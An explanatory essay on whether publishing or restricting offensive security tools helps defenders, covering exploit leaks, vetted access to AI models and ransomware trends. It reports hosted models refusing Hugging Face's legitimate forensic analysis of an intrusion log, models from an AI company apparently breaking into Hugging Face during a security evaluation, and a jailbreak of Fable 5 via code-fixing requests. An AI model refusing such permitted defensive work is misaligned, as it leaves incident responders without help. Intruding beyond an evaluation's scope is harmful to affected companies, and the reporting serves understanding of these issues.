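Google does not know how the Coruna kit changed hands, but suspects a market in "second hand" exploits. The security company iVerify, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), called its use the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones. iVerify also found similarities to earlier tools by developers affiliated with the US government. Similar code is weak evidence of origin, since exploit writers change employers and borrow techniques. Google does not name the company that made Coruna.

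The criminals could use flaws that were no longer secret. In January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit, Apple fixed the browser flaw that began the kit's newest chain, so Coruna worked only on phones whose owners had not updated them. Phones in Lockdown Mode, Apple's strictest security setting, were also safe because the kit stopped when it detected that setting.

DarkSword, a later iPhone exploit chain, spread among attackers while some of the flaws it exploited were still unpatched. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that several spyware vendors and suspected state groups had used it since at least November 2025, against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. The Russian group that had earlier used Coruna also used DarkSword. Google reported the flaws to Apple late in 2025, and Apple had patched them all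 by the release of iOS 26.3.

### Do secret tools harm fewer people?

Exploits seem to reach far fewer people while they stay secret. Most of the zero-days that Bilge and Dumitras studied had reached few machines before disclosure. Operation Triangulation, an espionage campaign that Russia blames on the NSA, used at least four zero-days, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Russian iPhone users* (2023) lists only the security company Kaspersky and diplomatic missions in Russia as suspected victims. Google sent warnings to several hundred accounts that Intellexa's customers had targeted with Predator, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator* (2025). WannaCry reached hundreds of times as many computers in a few days.

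Attackers have a practical reason for this restraint, because each use of a zero-day risks exposing it to someone who will report it. The owner of an expensive exploit therefore saves it for important targets. In Egypt, Intellexa's customer sent some targets links that worked only once, which makes an exploit harder for researchers to capture. This reason disappears when the software's maker patches the flaw or the exploit leaks. The criminals with Coruna no longer had a secret to protect, so they could attack everyone who visited their websites.

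The number of victims is also an incomplete measure of harm. Spyware customers choose targets for what they know or say. In 2019 WhatsApp found that attackers had used Pegasus against about 1,400 of its users, and the research group Citizen Lab identified more than 100 of them as journalists, human rights defenders and other members of civil society. For someone a government wants to imprison, having a phone's contents stolen may be much worse than losing files to WannaCry. Such people are also hard to protect, because defenders can't write a detection rule for an exploit they haven't seen.

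Leaks are easier to notice than secrets that are kept, so secrecy probably fails less often than the well-known cases suggest. The flaws in RAND's private collection typically stayed secret for years, and most of them presumably never caused anything like WannaCry. The leak rate can't be estimated because no one has a count of all the secret exploits that governments and companies hold. The known cases do show that theft, insiders and resale can each defeat secrecy, and that one failure can do more harm than years of narrow use.

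### A growing trade and attempts to limit it

Google publishes a yearly count of zero-days that attackers used before a patch was available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Google could attribute 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker. Spyware vendors and their customers accounted for 18 (43% of those attributed and 20% of the total), state espionage groups for 15, and groups seeking money for nine. This was the first time since Google began counting that spyware vendors and their customers came ahead of state espionage groups.

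Those shares are imprecise. The Record notes that the 18 include flaws that vendors probably, but not certainly, used. Charrier and colleagues count vulnerabilities rather than attacks, which inflates the figures for anyone who attacks phones, because several of the phone exploit chains that researchers found in 2025 needed three or more vulnerabilities. Many of the vendors' customers are governments, so the split between vendors and states is partly a split between states that buy exploits and states that develop their own. The figures also omit attackers who escaped detection. Even so, the ranking supports Charrier and colleagues' conclusion that vendors have given more customers access to zero-days than ever before.

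Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree limits on this trade. Governments, companies and civil society groups take part, and Google describes itself as a committed participant. In April 2025 the process produced a code of practice for states, which more than 20 governments endorsed. The code asks states to regulate vendors under their jurisdiction, make their own use of these tools lawful and subject to oversight, and consider a vendor's record before buying from it.

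The code is voluntary. Governments that already accept oversight are the most likely to follow it, while Operation Zero says it sells only to customers outside NATO. Vendors can also move to a country that has not signed. The code could still reduce demand, because many signatories buy these tools themselves, and a vendor that loses them as customers has less money to buy exploits.

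## Can attack tools be confined to vetted users?

A maker can also sell an attack tool openly but refuse customers it does not trust. If the vetting works, the tool reaches red teams but not criminals, and nobody has to keep a flaw secret as the NSA did with EternalBlue. Makers of commercial attack tools have done this for years. Lawmakers have similarly tried to distinguish legitimate users from criminal ones, and in 2026 AI companies began to restrict their most capable models to vetted customers.

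### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike consists of a small program that runs on a compromised machine and a server that sends it instructions. Through the server, an operator can read files, steal passwords and move to other machines. A red team uses Cobalt Strike to rehearse an intrusion for a client, and a ransomware gang can take the same steps before encrypting a victim's files.

Fortra, which makes the attack tool Cobalt Strike, checks buyers before selling them a licence. Criminals got around this by cracking the software (removing the code that enforces the licence). Security Affairs' *Operation Morpheus took down 593 Cobalt Strike servers used by threat actors* quotes a statement by Europol, the EU's police agency, that criminals had stolen older versions "in rare circumstances". Even rare thefts were enough to defeat the checks, because anyone can duplicate a cracked copy for free.

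Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked the ransomware families associated with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. Because the count is by ransomware family, some of those attacks may not have involved Cobalt Strike. One that did was the 2021 attack on Ireland's public health service. According to Microsoft, the attackers took over more than 80% of its systems and forced an organisation of more than 100,000 people offline. Britain's National Crime Agency also found illicit copies in its investigations of the Ryuk, Trickbot and Conti gangs.

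While criminals had free copies of Cobalt Strike, some defenders had trouble buying it. Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) relays a complaint that the previous owner had limited cybersecurity vendors' ability to buy the tool. These companies write the detection rules that other organisations rely on. The owner may have feared that vendors would use a licence to make the tool easier to detect, and so less useful to red teams.

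Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group for sharing threat information among healthcare organisations, then went to court. On 31 March 2023, a federal court in New York allowed them to disrupt the servers that criminals were using with cracked copies. A copy on a victim's machine receives no instructions without its server. In *Microsoft Teams Up to Take Legal Action Against Cybercriminals*, Pallardy expected the action to strain the criminals' resources but not stop them.

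Police were pursuing the cracked copies too. Operation Morpheus, a three-year effort led by the National Crime Agency, culminated in the last week of June 2024, when the agency and its partners acted against 690 malicious Cobalt Strike installations at 129 internet service providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 were offline. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* lists agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Poland among those that helped.

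In March 2025, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% over two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Number of Unauthorized Cobalt Strike Copies Plummets 80%*. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) adds that attackers in the United States had less than a week before a takedown, and credits automated notices to hosting companies. Fortra makes Cobalt Strike and has a commercial interest in showing that it controls its product. Its figure also counts copies rather than attacks, so the number would fall if gangs switched to other tools or hid their servers better.

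The fall is still large, and licensing helps explain it. Fortra licenses every lawful copy, so it can ask a court or a hosting company to act against unlicensed ones. Rapid7 can't do this with the free edition of Metasploit, because anyone may run it. Fortra's vetting failed to keep Cobalt Strike from criminals, but the licences made it easier to pursue them afterwards. The fall came more than ten years after the product's launch, and it took a lawsuit and police forces on three continents.

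### Shellter

Shellter disguises a program so that antivirus software does not recognise it. Red teams use it to test whether a client would detect an intruder using disguised programs. The Shellter Project, which sells it, says that its vetting prevented misuse from the launch of the Pro Plus edition in February 2023 until 2025.

The company released version 11.0 of its Elite edition on 16 April 2025, and criminals were using it by the end of the month, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers abuse Shellter Elite after software leak, vendor confirms*. They used it to hide infostealers, programs that collect passwords and other personal data from a victim's computer. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reports that the criminals spread the infostealers through phishing emails and YouTube comments.

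Elastic Security Labs' *Taking SHELLTER* found licence information in the criminals' disguised programs, and its timestamps suggested that several groups were sharing a single copy of Shellter. The Shellter Project confirmed that a company which had recently bought licences had leaked its copy "despite our rigorous vetting process" (The Hacker News, 2025). According to SecurityWeek, the Shellter Project could identify the customer only after Elastic provided samples, and it complained that Elastic should have warned it sooner.

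The vetting worked for about two years, then failed through one customer. This was a lesser failure than the one at Trenchant, where an insider sold the exploits on purpose, but the result was similar because the seller could not get the product back. The Shellter Project released an update, but it did not affect the copy criminals already had. Elastic published a program that removes Shellter's disguise from malware so that other defenders could examine it. Before the leak, defenders had little reason or opportunity to write such a program.

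### Germany's hacking-tools clause

Fortra and the Shellter Project chose their own customers. In 2007 Germany instead tried to define illegitimate tools in law, adding section 202c to its criminal code. The section covers anyone who makes, obtains, sells or distributes a computer program "whose purpose" is to commit certain offences, such as spying on data or intercepting it.

Schuster (2008) pointed out that "purpose" could mean two things. If it meant what a program can do, the clause would cover the dual-use tools that security staff use every day, and the legislative materials gave contradictory hints about this. The Register (2009) sympathised with the aim of keeping tools from malicious beginners but argued that the statute was too imprecise to do it. Researchers therefore had to guess whether a prosecutor would see a password cracker as a test tool or as evidence of a crime. Korolkova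 (2009), in *Password Recovery Tools Are Legal In Germany*, wrote that visitors to German trade fairs always asked her company, Elcomsoft, whether its tools were legal. Elcomsoft sells password-recovery software, so it had an interest in the answer, but the question shows that buyers were unsure.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dismissed several people's complaints against the clause on 18 May 2009 but read the clause narrowly. Under the ruling, *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the clause covers a program only if its author wrote or modified it with the intention of using it for one of the listed crimes, and that intention must be visible in some objective way. Slides presented at a Chaos Computer Club event quote the central passage and the court's remark that a program's suitability for crime is not enough. The court found that most of the complainants' tools fell outside the clause,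 and that where a tool fell inside it, the complainants lacked criminal intent.

Under this test, the researcher who wrote a harmless proof of concept for Heron would probably be safe, while someone who rewrote it to steal mail for a customer would not. The ruling protected security work, but it also meant that the clause did little about the tools intruders used most. Metasploit and Mimikatz were written to test and demonstrate weaknesses, so both probably fall outside the clause even when a criminal runs them. Prosecutors can still charge that criminal with the break-in, as they could before 2007.

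Researchers have been uncertain about the wider hacking laws for longer. In September 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court refused, without giving reasons, to hear a complaint from an IT expert accused in a case about the software company Modern Solution. Scherschel noted in *Federal Constitutional Court rejects appeal in Modern Solution case* that the refusal left it no clearer how these laws apply.

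### Export controls on intrusion software

An export licence is another way to vet users, with a government instead of the seller deciding who may buy. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of weapons and of technology with military uses. In 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software". They required licences for the platforms that command and deliver such software and for the technology used to develop it, but not for the software itself.

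The countries behind the change wanted to curb sales of surveillance products such as FinFisher to repressive governments. Just Security argued that the wording did not clearly achieve this and could burden providers of ordinary security software. It also reported that at least one seller reacted to the change. VUPEN, a French company that had supplied exploits to the NSA, announced that it would sell only to approved government agencies in approved countries.

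Researchers objected most strongly in 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to apply the controls. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* describes the main complaints. Symantec, FireEye and other vendors said that the definition of intrusion software also fitted their own protective products, some of which alter a running program to monitor it. The control on development technology would have covered proofs of concept and programs that find vulnerabilities automatically. If the researcher who found Heron's flaw had lived in the United States and Heron's maker had been in Japan, the researcher might, on a broad reading, have needed a licence before emailing the maker a working demonstration of the flaw. According to WorldECR's *Cyber surveillance* (2018), commenters gave the department many such scenarios and warned that the rule would discourage legitimate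 research around the world.

The department withdrew the proposal, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate. Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and took part in the talks, wrote in The Hill that the group wanted to avoid disruption to "internet defenses". In December 2017 the members agreed exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Moussouris told CyberScoop that researchers doing this work would no longer need a licence to share their tools abroad. The United States later adopted its own rule on "cybersecurity items". *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), from BIS, the bureau that administers export controls, explains how it applies.

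The exemptions distinguish between activities, which is easier than distinguishing between tools, because the same exploit can go to a product's maker or to someone who wants to attack the product. Getting the exemptions took four years. The spyware trade kept growing during that time, partly because export licences depend on the judgement of the exporting government, and many governments buy spyware. VUPEN's announcement is some evidence that the controls narrowed that company's sales, but a seller's description of its own restraint is hard to check.

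### Vetted access to AI models

A red team that buys Cobalt Strike receives a file that somebody can steal or leak. A dishonest customer of a hosted AI model could pass on an exploit the model wrote, but not the model itself. As long as nobody steals the weights, hosting therefore avoids the problem that undermined vetting by Fortra and the Shellter Project, whose customers held copies that could be stolen or leaked. The provider still has to decide which customers to admit.

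In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Instead it started Project Glasswing, which gave access to launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the money but called the restriction bad news for everyone who was not a trusted partner.

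Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the project, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each has to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By the time of the announcement, the first partners had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws.

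This rule makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible by admitting few users. If millions of people used Heron, its maker might qualify, and every customer who installed the resulting patches would benefit. A small hospital that runs Heron would not qualify, so it could not use the model to check its own network for configuration mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges the shortfall. It expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, but had admitted about 200. It says it cannot release such a model generally until it has safeguards strong and precise enough to block misuse without blocking defence, and that it knows of no AI developer that has them.

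Anthropic also plans to admit more defenders for specific tasks through its Cyber Verification Program. The unofficial guide *How to Use Claude Mythos* (mythos.one) reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, was open only to US organisations as of September 2026. If so, access now depends on a defender's country as well as the importance of its software.

OpenAI has let more people apply by accepting requests from individuals as well as organisations for its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. It may ask applicants about their cybersecurity experience, the defensive work they want to do and the account they will use, and it does not approve requests automatically. Individuals must be at least 18 and complete extra steps to secure the account, according to the help page for OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which now includes trusted access. OpenAI also considers the applicant's "ability to strengthen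 the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That criterion may favour people with an established reputation over students and volunteers, who could read Bugtraq just by subscribing.

Approved users still work under rules, but the model refuses fewer of their requests. OpenAI illustrates the difference with a known flaw in React, a widely used set of components for building websites. When an ordinary user asked GPT-5.5 for a proof of concept, the model either blocked the request and suggested applying for trusted access, or declined to write an exploit and offered a version scanner and detection rules instead. These are useful, but a scanner that reads version numbers can be wrong about whether a system is vulnerable, which is one reason administrators want a working exploit. *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI has a separate model for more specialised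 work, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it first offered only to organisations that secure critical infrastructure.

Some companies that publish attack tools have argued for wider access. SpecterOps (2026) signed an open letter from OpenAI saying that AI models suited to security work need to reach more defenders. SpecterOps employs red teams and maintains the free version of BloodHound, a tool that maps how an intruder could use permissions to move through a Windows network. The company argues that BloodHound helped defenders by showing them the same routes that attackers saw. This argument from experience is reasonable, but SpecterOps also sells services to the defenders it wants to equip.

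### The June 2026 controls

By June 2026 Anthropic was offering two related models. Fable 5 was available to the public, with safeguards that blocked much cybersecurity work, and Mythos 5 was available only to vetted Glasswing members. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

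Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to be sure of complying with the order. American defenders therefore lost access along with everyone else. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised other AI companies to consider whether they needed controls that check users' nationality, which few online services do.

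Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a jailbreak, or way around the model's safeguards, that involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no company can currently prevent every jailbreak, and that recalling a model over a narrow one would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

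This is one side's account of a dispute, and the government may have had evidence that it did not share. But outside specialists agreed with much of it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the restrictions. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the signatories traced the concern to a finding by Amazon researchers, and argued that other leading models had the same problem and that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. The letter had nearly 150 signatories by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They included Moussouris, who had helped to renegotiate the Wassenaar controls, and Paul Vixie, who had defended CERT's caution on Bugtraq in 1994. Stamos told Axios that the order had "set a precedent that American models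 can't do defensive security research".

The letter raised the same objection that researchers had made to the US export rule in 2015, that a restriction covering finding and fixing flaws affects defenders first because they are the ones who obey it. The 2017 exemptions for disclosure and incident response were meant to solve this, but the June order, as Anthropic described it, had no similar exemption. Attackers probably lost less if other public models could do the same work, but this holds only for the minor flaws in the demonstration. It does not show that attackers had an equal substitute for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had kept from the public because of its capabilities. Fable was back in service by July, when a company under attack tried to use it.

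### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the intruder was its own models, running in a security evaluation. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and needed to know what had happened, which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and which actions were decoys.

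Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff wanted AI models to read the log because reading it by hand would take days. They first sent it to leading models through the developers' paid services. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the services blocked the requests. The company wrote that the services' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". According to Fortune (2026), a later Hugging Face report named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused much of the work. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that the models had treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one.

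Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. The model decoded the intruder's files and helped reconstruct the sequence of events, and the analysis took hours. Running it locally also meant that Hugging Face did not have to send the stolen credentials in the log to another company, which it wanted to avoid.

The refusals were a different kind of failure from the leaks of Cobalt Strike and Shellter. The safeguards judged each request by its content, which in forensic work looks the same whoever sends it. Checking the customer's identity, as programmes such as Trusted Access for Cyber do, could have helped. But a company under attack has no time to wait for its application to be reviewed. Hugging Face advised other organisations to choose and test in advance a capable model that they can run themselves.

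Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and said it was passing its findings to the providers. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, drew a broader conclusion, writing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle "without issue", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That argument works for tasks such as reading a log, where refusing protects nobody if an open model will do the job. It is weaker for tasks that open models still do badly, because refusing those does deny attackers useful help.

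GLM-5.2 was also not equally available to everyone. According to Goniomma's *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026), a technology blog post, the model has about 750 billion parameters, and most people will not be able to run it locally until smaller versions appear. Hugging Face had the machines and staff to run it within days. A small company under the same attack would more likely depend on a hosted model, and would need to have been approved before the attack began.

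## Did open attack tools leave defenders stronger overall?

Secrecy and vetting have both failed at times, but their failures don't show that publication did better. Finding out would require comparing today's internet with one on which researchers had kept their exploits and tools to themselves, and no such internet exists. No country can serve as a control group either, because a tool posted in one country is available everywhere within minutes.

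### The missing comparison

The effect of publishing attack tools is hard to isolate because much else changed over the same period. Since Bugtraq opened in 1993, billions of people have come online. Software makers have started to send out updates automatically, which may be the reason for any improvement in security. Any increase in crime may be due to cryptocurrency, which has given criminals an easy way to collect ransoms.

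It is also unclear what alternative to compare with what happened. If researchers had never published anything, vendors might still be ignoring their reports, and criminals would probably have bought more tools from each other. If researchers stopped publishing tomorrow, vendors would keep most of the habits they have learned, and everything already published would stay online. Thompson's 2019 proposal was narrower than either scenario, since it concerned only the unrestricted release of tools. Someone can consistently believe that the openness of the 1990s did good and that the next Metasploit module will do harm.

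We can look at things that should have changed if defenders had become stronger, and ask what else could have changed them.

### Old flaws in old code

If finding and publishing flaws makes software safer, mature code should gradually run out of them. Ozment and Schechter tested this in *Milk or Wine* using OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. They tracked the flaws already present in the May 1998 release for seven and a half years. OpenBSD keeps a public record of every code change, so they could date when developers introduced and fixed each flaw.

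People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. In a statistical model fitted to the dates, the expected rate fell from about one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. The model also estimated that two-thirds of the old flaws had been found, which would leave about 40 hidden. The improvement was slow, with half of the reported old flaws taking more than two and a half years to be found.

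A falling vulnerability count can also mean that fewer people are looking, and Ozment and Schechter could not measure how many people examined the code or how skilled they were. Rescorla had earlier found no convincing fall for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, studied Mozilla's software and two web server programs, Apache and Tomcat. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. Counts can also rise because people start looking. OpenSSL's developers did so after the Heartbleed flaw of 2014 embarrassed the project, and by the end of 2016 they had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities.

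A longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, supports the OpenBSD result. It followed OpenBSD to 2020 and the Firefox browser from 2011 to 2020. The number of known flaws per line of code fell in both. New code did not become clearly safer, so the gain came from removing old flaws. The newest releases also looked safer than they were, because some of their flaws had not yet been found. Half of the OpenBSD flaws in the study lasted longer than 477 days before a patch, and half of the Firefox flaws longer than 308 days.

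These studies suggest that defenders gained overall, but they are stronger evidence for the value of finding flaws than of publishing them. Before the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, OpenBSD's developers had audited the code extensively and fixed many flaws without reporting them. Those fixes protected users as well as publicised ones did.

### Two prices that moved in opposite directions

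The price of an attack is a rough guide to how hard it is. The highest price brokers advertised for a way to hack into a phone rose sixfold between 2016 and 2024, and better phone security is one likely reason. Phones and browsers also usually update themselves, so when a researcher publishes a flaw after the patch is released, most users are protected without reading an advisory.

Initial access brokers, criminals who break into networks and sell the way in to others, now charge less for access to ordinary companies. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* cites figures from the cybercrime-prevention firm Darkweb IQ, which put the average price of access to a victim at about $1,400 in 2023 and $439 in 2026. Darkweb IQ attributed the fall to an oversupply of access caused by automation, AI-assisted tools and the passwords that infostealers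 collect. Proven access with high privileges at a large company still sells at a premium.

The price of phone exploits suggests stronger defences, while the price of access to networks suggests weaker ones, at least for networks that depend on staff to maintain them. Public tools alone can't explain either price change. Attackers don't need an exploit to use a stolen password, although the criminals who collected passwords with Shellter were using a professional tool.

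### Ransomware up to 2026

Ransomware gangs use many of the same tools as red teams, and their income is unusually easy to measure because victims pay in cryptocurrency, which leaves a public record. Chainalysis, a company that traces these payments, found about $820 million in ransoms for 2025, compared with $892 million for 2024, but expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments. The current figure is somewhat below those for 2020 and 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. Claimed attacks rose by half in 2025, so gangs earned roughly 40% less per claimed attack.

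Victims have also become much less willing to pay. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* reports that 78.9% of victims paid in 2022, 62.8% in 2024 and 28% in 2025. Coveware, which helps victims respond to ransomware, reports in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that nearly 80% of its cases in the third quarter of 2026 ended without payment. But the median payment in Chainalysis's data rose from $12,738 in 2024 to nearly $60,000 in 2025.

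The number of attacks is less certain because it comes from the websites where gangs name their victims. Chainalysis (2026), in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, warns that some of these claims are false. The incident-response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several gangs had reposted old victims or copied names from other gangs' sites. False claims would make the share of victims who paid look lower than it was. However, Coveware's figure does not depend on these sites and also shows that most victims refuse to pay.

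Monthly and quarterly changes in ransomware activity are hard to interpret. *Ransomware Surges in July After Q2 Lull* (Coker, 2026) reported a 19% rise in attacks from June to July 2026. A few months earlier, the number of active gangs had fallen from 85 to 71 in one quarter. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* describes a recurring pattern in which police break up one gang and its members join the surviving gangs, which then grow.

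Defenders seem to be losing, judging by the number of victims, but the refusals to pay suggest that more of them can recover. Chainalysis attributes the refusals to better incident response, pressure from regulators and police action. Victims have also learned that criminals often keep data they promised to delete. None of these causes required anyone to publish an attack tool. But Arete also cites wider use of security software that watches individual machines for signs of an intruder. Developers test such software against Mimikatz and Metasploit, so public tools probably deserve a small part of the credit.

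Some gangs have stopped using software flaws. Coveware describes leaked chat logs from the Silent Ransom Group, which had largely given up encrypting files and now steals data and threatens to release it. Such groups look up senior lawyers on their firms' websites, then email and phone them until one makes a mistake. More secure software may have pushed criminals to target people instead, or they may have found phone calls cheaper. Either way, patches and published exploits have little effect on these attacks.

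### Who gains and who loses

Even if defenders are stronger on average, a large amount of risk may have shifted from one group to another. Big companies with security staff can use everything that is published, from proofs of concept to Atomic Red Team. A school with one part-time technician faces the same attackers but benefits only from the patches, if somebody installs them. Kapoor and Narayanan believe openness worked in cybersecurity, but in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute they count schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems that are still poorly defended.

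Criminals seem to be moving towards these weaker targets. Corsin Camichel, founder of eCrime.ch, which counts claimed attacks, told Chainalysis that he sees fewer large, headline-grabbing intrusions and more attacks on small and medium-sized firms. He attributes this to gangs assuming that smaller victims pay faster. Fadilpašić (2026) reported the same trend in July in *Ransomware attacks hit SMBs harder than ever as cybercrime gang rivalry*. Criminals still attack large organisations too. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover caused about $2.5 billion in economic damage, and a breach at the dialysis company DaVita exposed the records of almost 2.7 million patients.

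If big companies have become harder to attack partly by testing themselves with public tools, some attackers may have moved on to small firms, which would then be suffering part of the harm the big companies avoided. The gains also tend to come later than the losses. Attackers had been using Mimikatz for more than a decade before Microsoft turned on protection against it by default in every edition of Windows. Small firms that buy new computers today get that protection, but it came too late for any that intruders had already ruined.

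### A small model

A simple calculation shows why informed people can disagree about the sign of the overall effect. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose that 10,000 organisations each run one Heron server and that the patch is already out. A researcher is deciding whether to publish a working exploit. Let u be the share of organisations that never patch and T the average number of days that the others take. Over the following year, the average server is open to attack for

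D = 365u + (1 − u)T days.

Let A be the number of attackers who have a working exploit. Suppose that each of them breaks into one server for every 100,000 server-days of exposure, where one unpatched server on one day counts as one server-day. The number of break-ins in the year is then

B = A × 10,000 × D / 100,000 = A × D / 10.

Publication raises the number of attackers with an exploit, A, because it gives one to people who could not have written it. It shortens the time administrators take to patch, T, because they can test their own servers and have a reason to hurry. If a share s of the A attackers would have had an exploit anyway, then s × A attackers would have one without publication.

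| | Well-kept servers | Neglected servers |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers with the exploit if the researcher publishes | 50 | 50 |
| Share who would have had it anyway (s) | 80% | 20% |
| Organisations that never patch (u) | 2% | 30% |
| Average days the others take, without publication | 60 | 60 |
| Average days the others take, with publication | 20 | 40 |
| Average exposure without publication | 66 days | 152 days |
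| Average exposure with publication | 27 days | 138 days |
| **Break-ins without publication** | **264** | **152** |
| **Break-ins with publication** | **135** | **688** |

Publishing the exploit roughly halves break-ins at well-kept servers and more than quadruples them at neglected ones. Both settings are plausible. Skilled attackers can often rebuild an exploit from the patch, which raises s, but many criminals can't write one, which lowers it. Exim was patched slowly, which suggests that a large u is realistic for some products.

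In the model, publication reduces break-ins only if exposure with publication, divided by exposure without it, is smaller than s, the share of attackers who would have had an exploit anyway. For the well-kept servers that ratio is 41%, so publishing helps if s is above 41%. For the neglected servers it is 91%, because organisations that never patch account for 110 of the 138 days of average exposure, and publicity does not shorten those days.

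Publication leaves some organisations worse off even in the favourable setting. Of the 10,000 organisations with well-kept servers, 200 never patch. Publication raises expected break-ins among those 200 from 29 to 37, while lowering them among the other 9,800 from 235 to 98. In this model, organisations that never patch are worse off whenever publication adds even one attacker.

The model leaves out several things. Attackers who lack an exploit for Heron might use one for another product, so some of the extra break-ins at Heron's users would have happened elsewhere. The additional attackers may be less capable than those who already had an exploit. A maker embarrassed by publication may also write safer code for years, which would not show up in a one-year count.

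The calculation changes for two other kinds of publication. The first is disclosure of a flaw that the maker doesn't know about. Without disclosure there is no patch, and every server stays exposed for as long as the flaw stays secret, which can be years. The second is release of a tool such as Mimikatz, which no single patch disables. This sets u at 100%, so exposure is 365 days whether or not anyone publishes, and every additional attacker adds break-ins. Publishing the tool can help defenders only by leading to detection rules or a redesign that make more attacks fail. If 70% of the attackers would have had an equivalent tool anyway, then to break even, defenders would have to stop 30% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

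### What informed people conclude

Richard Bejtlich, a former chief security officer of Mandiant, thinks the tools now help intruders more than their writers admit. In *Security community tools help intruders* (2020), written while he worked for the network-security company Corelight, he argued that testers and researchers had taken on attackers' development costs, and that their public work now matched or exceeded what many leading hacking groups could build. Those groups are few and attack only some organisations. Once a researcher publishes an equivalent tool, any criminal can use it, which puts organisations that spy agencies would have ignored at risk.

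Bejtlich accepted much of the case for publication, including the claim that finding flaws improves security over the medium and long term. He saw no point in asking researchers to keep their tools private, since they would not agree, so he asked them to release detection and mitigation advice with each tool. In the model, his proposal would help defenders stop more attacks just as the number of attackers rises.

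Patrick Fussell, who leads the IBM team that simulates attacks on clients, writes in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that sharing such knowledge among professionals has usually been worth the harm, provided that people think about how prominently they publish and for whom. Part of his reason is that applying a published technique used to take skill. Less experienced attackers had to set up a laboratory, work through failures and practise, which gave defenders time to respond. He doubts that the benefits will keep outweighing the harm now that AI models learn from the same publications.

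Kapoor and Narayanan are more confident that openness worked, but their main example is fuzzers and similar software that finds flaws. That example provides little evidence about Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, which are used after a break-in. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the transition was painful. For a time, they write, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites and search engines, and government action might plausibly have reduced the damage.

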